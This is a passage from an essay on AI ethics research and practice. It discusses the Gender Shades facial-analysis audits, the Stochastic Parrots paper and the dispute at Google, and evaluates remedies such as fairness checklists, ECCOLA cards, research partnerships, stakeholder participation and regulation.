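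Photo quality is unlikely to be the main explanation for the errors. The European portraits did tend to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were consistent and of good quality and whose parliament had both lighter- and darker-skinned members. Microsoft's service labelled every man and every lighter-skinned woman there correctly, but got 23.8% of the darker-skinned women wrong. Buolamwini and Gebru did not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors, since the services' training data might also have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting oneself as a man or a woman.

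### What the companies changed

The researchers sent the companies a version of the paper, without company names, about seven weeks before the results appeared in the press. IBM and Microsoft both issued contrite statements, according to Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021). Gebru had given her managers at Microsoft little warning. A product manager questioned her about the study, but there were no further consequences, and the lab put a *New York Times* article about the study on its homepage. In Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019), IBM described its later contact with Buolamwini as "a very fruitful relationship". That contact influenced a new IBM database of a million face images, meant to be more diverse than earlier ones. The database raised another ethical problem because IBM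 took the images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and the people in them had never agreed to this use.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates by between 5.7 and 8.3 points. Microsoft had cut the gap in error rates between its best and worst groups from 20.8 points to 1.5. IBM still mislabelled about 17% of darker-skinned women.

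The follow-up also covered two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's service mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's, from a much smaller company, mislabelled 22.5%. These error rates suggest being named made a difference, and IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. But nobody had tested Amazon's or Kairos's services in 2017, so those might have been improving too. The test also used well-lit portraits of people facing the camera, and a service that improved on those might still do badly with ordinary snapshots.

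The companies had a commercial reason to act, since reducing errors for one group made the whole product more accurate. They were also competitors, and any customer could now compare their results.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, called the follow-up research misleading in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Rekognition, which Amazon was selling to police, could both analyse faces and match them to identities.

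Amazon objected mainly that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as sex, whereas police use facial recognition, which checks whether two photos show the same person. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, took Amazon's side in its *Note to Press* (2019), saying the two were as different as "apple trees and apple sauce". The distinction is real, and a 31% error rate at guessing sex does not mean that police would misidentify 31% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini replied, Biometric Update reported, that every system that analyses faces needs checking for harmful bias, and that even an accurate one could be abused.

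Later evidence partly supports her. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 facial recognition algorithms. When they compared two photos, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The industry as a whole therefore had a similar problem with recognition, but these results do not show how well Rekognition performed.

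Amazon also said that accuracy depends on the confidence threshold. A service can give a confidence score for each guess, and a customer can ignore guesses that score below a chosen threshold. IBM's results give this objection some support. When IBM ran its own version of the *Gender Shades* test and counted only guesses made with more than 99% confidence, it reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women. The auditors, who counted every guess, found 17%. But counting every guess was more realistic for at least one Amazon customer, a sheriff's office in Washington County. Amazon told police to use a threshold of 99%, but a spokesperson for the office said, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold."

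Amazon also disputed the measurements. It said the results did not match its own extensive testing, according to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Campus Safety's *Is Amazon's Face-Detection Service Racially Biased?* reports that Matt Wood, an Amazon executive, said the researchers had not tested the latest version of the service. Either point could be right, since five months passed between the test and its publication.

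About 45 researchers from universities and industry then signed an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police, according to Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon's Rekognition*. Some worked for Amazon's rivals. In June 2020, during nationwide protests over racial justice, Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for at least a year, IBM left the facial recognition market, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until a federal law regulated it. The protests were probably the more immediate cause, though the audits had given critics figures to cite for two years.

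*Gender Shades* was easy to check because it named the products, gave a number for each and used photos anyone could find on parliamentary websites. MIT News adds that the services gave only two possible answers, which made mistakes simple to count. These features didn't make Amazon accept the result, but they kept the argument fairly concrete, because the two sides disagreed about tasks, thresholds and software versions, all of which were testable.

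### What *Stochastic Parrots* claimed

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models had become too big. They used other people's findings and arguments to support several claims, and ran no new experiments. Some of these claims have held up much better than others, so each needs separate treatment.

Bender and colleagues based their claim about energy on a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues. In an extreme case, training one model while automatically searching for its best design produced an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) gives the same study's estimate for a single training run of BERT, a Google model used in search, which was about 435 times smaller. However,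 developers train models many times, and Bender and colleagues pointed out that running a model for its users might eventually take more energy than training it. They also argued that the environmental harm was unfairly distributed, because climate change does the most harm to people who benefit least from English-language models.

Bender and colleagues argued that training data taken from the web is not representative, even when there is a huge amount of it. OpenAI gathered the data for GPT-2, one of its early models, by following links from the forum site Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67% of Reddit's American users were men. Filters could make the data even less representative. One large dataset left out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex, which would also have removed many pages written by and for gay and transgender people. Bender and colleagues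 recommended that developers collect only as much data as they could afford to document.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also denies that language models understand language. It argues that a model learns from text alone, so it learns which words go together but not what they mean. Readers are so used to finding an intention behind words that they supply the meaning themselves. A "stochastic parrot" is a system that strings words together according to probability. If this argument is correct, high scores on tests of understanding are misleading, and researchers who chase them may be neglecting better approaches.

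The remaining claims concerned harm and misuse. Models could repeat stereotypes, or produce propaganda that makes an extremist forum look busier than it is. Fluent mistranslations could mislead people. The paper gives the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Models could also reveal personal information from their training data.

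### The dispute at Google

Four of the six people who wrote the draft worked at Google. According to Simonite, Gebru told Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, about it in October 2020, and he replied that he would learn from reading it. The draft passed an internal review and was submitted to a conference. In late November another executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove her name and those of several members of her team. Gebru's manager was instructed to read her a document listing the paper's faults, but not to send it to her. By her account, the document suggested no specific edits and said that the paper was too bleak and that Google had "engineered" its own uses of language models to avoid the problems.

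Dean gave the company's reasons in an email to staff, which appears in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. He also said the paper ignored research on making large models more efficient and less biased. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before she began writing and had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers. Both accounts of the timing could be true, because telling colleagues about a planned paper is different from submitting it for formal review.

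MIT Technology Review obtained the draft, which had 128 references and mentioned several efforts to shrink models and measure their bias, but described them as insufficient. Dean may have had a point about some missing work, since measuring bias is not the same as reducing it. But authors usually deal with missing references by adding them, and Emily Bender, the paper's lead author and a linguist at the University of Washington, said she was happy to. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his own papers for sensitive information and never for the quality of their literature reviews. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

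Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and set up a more open process. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave after a transition period. She also emailed a group of women colleagues, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and urging them to stop writing documents about diversity because the documents had no effect. Kacholia refused the conditions and ended her employment immediately, citing parts of the second email. Google maintains that Gebru resigned, but she says it fired her.

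It is unclear how much of this was about the paper. Gebru had clashed with managers over the treatment of women and Black employees, and Simonite could not find out who decided to block the paper or why. Some people suspected that Google was protecting its search and advertising business, and others suspected that rival ethics teams felt she was intruding on their work. Afterwards, Google required more input from lawyers and product teams on research into sensitive topics. In May 2021 it announced that language models would become more central to its search engine and voice assistant.

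### Whether misjudging AI cost the field its credibility

Alberto Romero, who writes the AI newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks that AI ethicists later damaged their own cause. In *Why No One Wants AI Ethics Anymore*, he says he still agrees with them about biased systems, data taken without consent and unaccountable companies. But he argues that prominent ethicists belittled what the models could do, and that once ChatGPT was available, anyone with a phone could see that it was useful. In a second article, he compares the ethicists' case to a chain with one weak link, which gave people an excuse to reject all of it.

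Romero quotes a similar warning from Kristian Lum, a University of Chicago professor involved with the FAccT conference, which had published the paper. Lum wrote that "the snake oil narrative" about language models threatened the field's credibility. She accepted that the models made stupid mistakes, but argued that treating them as powerful would make research on their risks more urgent.

Romero relies on his own impressions, mostly of arguments on social media, and cites no survey of practitioners. He also admits that much of the damage came from people who used "stochastic parrot" as a slogan. Still, his argument is plausible. Engineers know a good deal about what models can do, and if an ethicist is confidently wrong about that, engineers may well doubt the ethicist's competence on subjects they themselves know less about. The slogan's users are also not solely to blame, because Bender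 and colleagues wrote that "no actual language understanding is taking place".

By late 2026, language models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major problem in theoretical computer science, along with a version written for a proof-checking program. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed it that month in "The Mathocalypse".

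These results most weaken the claim about understanding. Bender and colleagues had said that the coherence of a model's text is in the eye of the beholder, but a program can check a model's proof without a reader to supply the meaning. One can still argue that real understanding requires an intention to communicate, which a model may lack, but then the claim implies very little about what models can do. The related worry that research on large models was leading the field "down the garden path" also looks mistaken, though nobody can know what the neglected approaches would have achieved.

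The usual reply to Romero's argument is that the claims about data and harm never depended on the one about understanding. This is mostly right. Web text overrepresents some people no matter how capable the model trained on it is. Bender and colleagues say explicitly that the risk of leaking personal information does not depend on how coherent a model seems. The energy claim depends on how efficient models are and how much people use them, and people may use a better model more. Misuse becomes a greater worry as models improve, because models that write better can produce more convincing propaganda.

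Biased data has turned out to affect output less directly than the paper suggests. In the hiring tests by Gao, Jiang and Yan, most of the newer models favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, which is hard to explain by the overrepresentation of white supremacist views online. The paper also recommends collecting only as much data as a team can document. That might have seemed a small sacrifice in 2021, when the paper questioned whether ever larger models were leading anywhere. Now that larger models are more capable, anyone who recommends it has to explain why it would be worth giving up some of that capability.

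### Why the responses differed

A company that doubted *Gender Shades* could run the test itself, as IBM did. *Stochastic Parrots* made some measurable claims, such as those about the energy used in training and the share of Reddit's users who are men, but no single test could show whether models were too big. The paper mentioned BERT more than a dozen times but reported no error rate for any Google product, so Google had no measured fault to fix or dispute. Dean's published objections were therefore about the paper's references and the review procedure.

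The companies also had different amounts to lose. For Microsoft and IBM, guessing a person's sex was one feature in a bundle of services, and more varied training photos could improve it. Accepting the main recommendations of *Stochastic Parrots* would have slowed a technology that Google was building into its search engine. Amazon faced the same kind of evidence as Microsoft and IBM, but it was defending sales to police, and it fought the result. Its response suggests that commercial interest can outweigh a clear measurement, although Amazon had some reasonable technical objections.

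Gebru's position inside each company may have mattered too. Microsoft kept its research division fairly separate from its business so that researchers could publish freely. One Google employee told Simonite that research there met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising.

Even so, Google did not reject all criticism from Gebru's team. The team noticed that Smart Reply, a Gmail feature that suggests short answers to emails, tended to refer to engineers as "he". A member of the team spoke quietly with an engineer on the project, and after further conversations Google stopped the feature from suggesting gendered pronouns. The team also helped persuade Google to limit its face recognition service to identifying public figures for carefully vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon were selling theirs much more widely. Google gave up possible revenue in that case,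 so money alone does not explain its decisions. In each case, though, the team asked for a change to only one product.

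## What brings research and practice closer

Gebru's team got gendered pronouns out of Smart Reply partly because one of its members could talk to an engineer on the project. Most companies have no in-house ethics researcher, so people have proposed other ways to connect research with practice, ranging from card decks to legislation. Each deals with a different cause of the gap. Researchers have seldom measured whether any of them changes what a company builds.

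### A fairness checklist designed with practitioners

In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) designed a fairness checklist with the people who would use it. They interviewed 14 practitioners, drafted a checklist and revised it after each of two rounds of workshops. In all, 48 people from 12 technology companies took part. The researchers wanted to avoid a mistake made in aviation, where aircraft manufacturers wrote pilots' checklists and airlines seldom adapted them. Pilots skipped items that seemed to repeat other checks, or ran several together, and such misuse contributed to a series of crashes in the 1980s.

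Many earlier checklists had a section for each ethical principle. The practitioners wanted one that followed the order of their work, so this one has six stages: envision, define, prototype, build, launch and evolve.

Suppose a company is building a model that predicts which hospital patients will miss an appointment, so that clinics can double-book their slots. At the checklist's first stage, the team lists everyone the system will affect and how each group could gain or lose. Clinics would waste less time, but one patient would have to wait whenever both turn up for the same slot.

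The team then examines its data and chooses its fairness criteria. It may find that patients without a car miss more appointments. The model would double-book these patients more often, and those who did arrive would wait longest. The team might decide that waiting times should be similar for patients of different races, ages and disabilities. It should also look at combinations of these groups, because considering each group separately can hide harm to people who belong to several, as the preamble to Microsoft's *AI Fairness Checklist* points out.

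During prototyping, the team tests the system with varied users and breaks the results down by group. If the team finds a harm it can't reduce, it records why and considers abandoning the product. Before launch, the team asks patients, clinicians and colleagues for comments and sets up a way to handle complaints. After launch, it keeps checking waiting times and considers withdrawing the system if they no longer meet the criteria.

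The checklist doesn't specify how large a difference in waiting times is acceptable. Some practitioners had feared that a fixed threshold would be easy to game, so Madaio and colleagues left thresholds out. A product manager will still have to decide what is responsible enough to ship.

A checklist like this mainly addresses the poor fit between ethics tools and daily work. Participants hoped it would also give people more authority to raise problems, since an official step in the process would let them do so without seeming like troublemakers. One described having to be "this annoying squeaky wheel". But many thought the checklist would work only if senior leaders made fairness a priority, and some worried that teams would tick the boxes without discussing anything.

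In a follow-up study, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 13 practitioners at seven organisations how they would adapt the checklist to their own products. One liked a question about who gains or loses power through a system, but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?" Participants generally thought that product managers should adapt the checklist, but many were unsure who would decide whether a team had completed an item.

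Only three of the 13 interviewees had used this checklist before, and all four researchers worked at Microsoft, which publishes it. The interviews are good evidence of why a checklist might stall inside a company, but not of whether teams that use it release fairer products.

### The ECCOLA cards

*ECCOLA* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2020) turns ethics guidelines from the EU and the engineering body IEEE into a deck of 21 cards. Each card explains why an issue matters, lists questions about it, gives an example and leaves room for notes. For each round of work, a team picks the cards that suit it, keeps them at hand, and afterwards checks that it has done what it planned.

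*Implementation of Ethically Aligned Design with Ethical User stories* (Halme, Agbese and colleagues, 2021) describes how a project on digital port terminals used the cards. One part of the project dealt with passengers, including virtual check-in and video surveillance. The people responsible for it chose five cards: traceability, privacy and data, system security, system safety, and auditability. In an online workshop, participants from the project's companies and institutions discussed each card for about ten minutes and wrote down their concerns.

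Researchers then turned these notes into "user stories", a format that software teams already use to state what somebody needs from a program. In one story, a data analyst needs to know that the data the project has bought is of good quality and unbiased. Each story includes a test of whether the developers have met the need. The suggested test for this one was that they keep documentation and logs of their data sources. A developer could act on that more easily than on a principle such as "be fair", but the logs would show only where the data came from, not whether it was biased.

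The project's three workshops produced more than 300 notes. People evidently had concerns they had not raised elsewhere, but the number of notes does not show whether anyone changed the terminal because of them.

An earlier trial came closer to measuring decisions. Twenty-seven student teams used successive versions of the cards in 2019 while developing ideas for self-navigating ships. Vakkuri and colleagues read the teams' notes and found that the teams had changed their ideas because of their ethical analysis. However, the trial had no comparison teams working without cards, and students can change an idea much more easily than a company can change a product. The researchers also tried a version of the cards for blockchain software with two developers on a real project, who used about six cards in each round of work.

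Vakkuri and colleagues argue that it is hard to prove the effect of such a method with numbers, because nobody has a benchmark for what counts as ethical enough. The lack of a benchmark does make it hard to measure how ethical a product is, but researchers could still count the design changes that teams make with and without the cards, and ask independent judges whether the changes reduce harm.

The students ignored the prescribed order of the cards, and no team reported using the academic references, so Vakkuri and colleagues dropped both, along with much of the jargon. If isolation makes research hard to use, a few weeks of contact with users evidently helped here.

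It is less clear whether people keep using a method when they don't have to. Before inventing ECCOLA, the researchers had asked five student teams to use a decision procedure from business ethics. It led to discussions about ethics, but the teams quickly lost their commitment once the procedure was no longer compulsory. *A Deployment Model to Extend Ethically Aligned AI Implementation Method ECCOLA* (2021) gives a more hopeful account, in which ECCOLA makes developers and product managers pay more attention to ethics even without enforcement, although paying attention is easier than giving up time before a deadline.

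*Governance of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Systems* (2021) notes that ECCOLA had not yet been analysed beyond its development and validation. *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI-Based Systems* (2025) mentions case studies of ECCOLA, as well as a similar 26-card deck that 40 computing students found practical. Such approval is weak evidence that people will use a tool, since practitioners in the self-driving trial who found the guide relatable did not always want to adopt it.

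### Advice from outside the company

Some practitioners need someone to ask more than a tool. In the survey by Morley and colleagues, 91% of respondents said designing AI ethically was very important, but fewer than two thirds were confident they knew whom to approach with a concern. Only 13% thought a company's executives should be responsible for ethical design. Interviewees said that without support from senior leaders, employees who feel responsible risk burnout and retaliation, and several mentioned what had happened to Gebru.

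Morley and colleagues have developed the idea of "ethics as a service", in which a company splits its ethics work with an independent outside body. Digital Catapult, a British organisation that supports start-ups, provides an example. A start-up answers questions such as whether its training data suits the intended use and whether outsiders have an easy way to raise concerns. At several stages of development, it discusses its answers with members of an independent ethics committee. It can also consult a catalogue of technical tools, such as software for finding bias in data.

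Consulting an ethics adviser mainly addresses a lack of expertise, and it probably suits small companies best. Deng and colleagues found that start-ups struggle more than large companies to find time and staff for responsible AI. But Morley and colleagues do not report how many products changed after a consultation. An adviser whom the company can ignore also does nothing about a lack of authority.

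Several interviewees wanted outsiders to have more power and suggested requiring AI companies to insure themselves against ethical harms. An insurer could then demand an impact assessment before providing cover, as it might inspect a building before insuring it. Another proposal is a review board like those that approve medical research. Deng and colleagues report that such boards are rare in AI companies and often lack clear authority or funding.

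### Long partnerships

A consultation may last an afternoon, which is too short for a researcher to learn much about how an organisation works. Between 2013 and 2015, the research arm of the US Department of Education funded 27 longer partnerships between researchers and state or local education agencies. Each had two years to investigate a practical problem, such as why a particular group of students was doing badly, and identify possible solutions.

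Farrell, Davidson and colleagues (2018), in *A Descriptive Study of the IES Researcher–Practitioner Partnerships in Education Research Program*, surveyed 114 participants and interviewed 95 of them. Almost all the researchers said they had become better at doing research that meets practitioners' needs, and most practitioners said they had become better at using research. If isolation is the problem, these are the changes one would hope for. Nearly all participants said they would join another partnership.

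In about a third of the partnerships, participants said the work had contributed to a new or revised policy. That is a reasonable result for short projects meant mainly to understand a problem. But the result is self-reported, and Farrell and colleagues say their study can't support conclusions about the programme's impact. Most of the partners had worked together before, and 19 of the 27 partnerships already had a formal data-sharing agreement. Agencies this open to research might have revised their policies without the programme.

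District leaders in the partnerships used research in much the same ways as leaders in a national sample, but they were less likely to use it only to persuade others and more likely to adopt researchers' methods in their own work.

Three problems recurred: staff left, researchers worked more slowly than the agencies, and the people with the power to act on the findings were not always involved. All three would probably be worse in a technology company, where reorganisations are frequent and deadlines are short. The company could easily retire a chatbot before researchers finished a two-year study of it.

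Access to data would be another obstacle. Unlike a school district, a company has competitors that could profit from a published finding. It may also fear lawsuits, and its confidentiality rules can prevent staff from even giving an interview. Researchers could partly address this by working on the company's own computers and taking away only summary results. That would protect customers' records and trade secrets, but it wouldn't reassure a company that fears what the summary will show.

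Participants named mutual interest and trust as the most important conditions for starting a partnership. A lender and a researcher may well both want to measure bias more accurately, but a company that sells emotion-reading software seems less likely to join a partnership to study whether anyone should sell it.

### Involving the people a system affects

Even when practitioners and researchers work together closely, they can overlook what matters to everyone else, so many guidelines recommend involving the people a system will affect. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* examines whether companies do this, through a review of 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, followed by a survey of 130 practitioners and interviews with ten of them.

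Research has found that companies often involve outsiders, but for different reasons from those in the guidance. Of the 29 organisations behind the guidance, 26 recommended participation as a way to give affected people more power over decisions. Only 11% of the practitioners gave this reason. Many more wanted to understand people's needs (58%) or make a product easier to use (48%), and interviewees explained that the underlying aim was to sell the product.

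Commercial aims also influenced who took part. Of the practitioners, 58% had involved typical users. Only 4% had involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected it. Similarly, 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved any of them. Teams were not significantly more likely to involve a group if they expected to affect it. For the general public, that test could easily have missed a real difference, because only about five of the 130 practitioners had involved the public.

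Outsiders usually became involved late, to try a prototype or test how easy it was to use. In the appointment example, patients might comment on the wording of a reminder but have no say in whether clinics should double-book. None of the ten interviewees had set a system's goals with its users or other people it would affect.

Participation could correct for what both engineers and academics miss, but it gives participants no authority. Nearly half of the interviewees said the hard part was getting their organisation to act on what it had heard. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management cared only about bad publicity.

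Most survey respondents came from Prolific, so the percentages are rough. The study also describes current practice and does not test a remedy. Companies that gave affected people a real say early on might get quite different results, but the survey included too few of them to tell.

### Law as a reason to use research

In that survey, 28% of practitioners said they involved outsiders to meet legal requirements, and those who did ranked this second among their reasons. Morley and colleagues likewise conclude that practitioners act on ethical principles mainly because of the law. Respondents most often said their companies followed the principles of privacy and security (41%), both of which data protection law already covered.

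Law helps because ethical work costs money. A company that delays a product to test it may lose customers to one that doesn't. A rule that binds both companies removes much of this disadvantage. The rule also creates demand for research, because a company that must show it has looked for bias needs a method for doing so. In one project that Deng and colleagues describe, researchers designed an impact assessment form with developers and compliance specialists, who praised it for matching both the EU's AI Act and their existing work.

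The AI Act's main test is still to come, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed its duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). Since 2 August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher ("The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...", The Next Web, August 2026).

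Deng and colleagues found that companies often wrote policies and hired staff because they expected regulation. The postponement gives such companies more time to prepare, but it could also weaken budget requests that ethics professionals had based on the deadline.

The main objection is that companies can satisfy the law with paperwork. Deng and colleagues cite Edelman's research on American employers, who responded to vague anti-discrimination laws by setting up procedures. Courts accepted the procedures as evidence of good faith even where treatment of employees had not changed. Waldman later found a similar pattern in privacy law, and AI companies may be starting to do the same. Studies in finance, recruitment and healthcare found that organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement without assigning anyone qualified to do it. Vlasceanu and Jay call much the same thing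 "compliance theatre".

How serious this objection is depends on what a law requires. Deng and colleagues recommend requiring companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. In the appointment example, the team could write on a form only that it had assessed fairness. A better record would include the finding that disabled patients were waiting longer and the change the team made to the double-booking rule in response. An inspector could check that record against the product.

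The best evidence that law can change decisions comes from US lending, where bias testing became routine and a few lenders went on to choose fairer models. But the same laws discouraged many lenders from using methods that researchers recommend. Morley and colleagues also point out that practitioners can learn from the law what they could do, but not what they should do.

### What researchers have measured

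| Remedy | Cause it mainly addresses | What the studies recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness checklist | Tools that do not fit daily work | Practitioners' opinions, and how they would adapt it |
| ECCOLA cards | Tools that do not fit daily work | Notes, user stories and changes to students' ideas |
| Outside advisers | Lack of expertise | What practitioners want, but not what advice achieves |
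| Long partnerships | Lack of contact | Participants' reports, including of new policies |
| Involving affected people | Neglect of outsiders' interests | Who takes part, when and why |
| Law | Lack of a reason to act | Practitioners' accounts of new tests and policies, and of some changes to models |

Of these studies, only those of the student teams, the education partnerships and the lenders recorded changes in decisions. None of them compared similar groups with and without the remedy. Most of the other studies measured whether people liked a remedy or thought it would work.

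A company could get better evidence without much extra effort by introducing a checklist in one division at a time, in random order. It could then compare how many problems were fixed before release in divisions using the checklist and in those that had not yet started. Surgical checklists are easier to evaluate because hospitals already count deaths and complications. An AI company would first have to agree on what counts as a fixed problem.

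### The cost to independence

Most of these remedies bring researchers closer to companies, which may make it harder for them to criticise those companies. Deng and colleagues write that an evaluation paid for by a company is not truly independent, because the company has chosen what to assess and on what terms. The Pymetrics audit is an example. Outside advisers face the same problem whenever the company they advise is paying them.

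Partnerships face this problem too, but the education programme avoided part of it because the federal government, rather than the agencies being studied, paid for the research. A public funder could do the same for AI and require a contract that lets researchers publish whatever they find once the company has checked the text for trade secrets. But the company would still control access to its data, and researchers who hoped to be invited back might soften their conclusions.

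Co-designed tools are less exposed to company influence because anyone can read and criticise a published checklist, but the companies' own staff still influence what goes into one. Leaving out numerical thresholds makes the fairness checklist harder to game, but it also means that no product can clearly fail. Companies can influence consultations with affected people more directly, since they decide whom to ask. One interviewee in the participation study described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

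Law depends least on a company's goodwill, provided that inspectors can examine the product as well as the company's documents. Researchers can also independently test products that are on sale. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru needed access to the services that developers used, but not the companies' cooperation. These tests can't reveal how a company chose its training data or what it tested before launch, but they can show whether a product works as well as the company and its research partners say.
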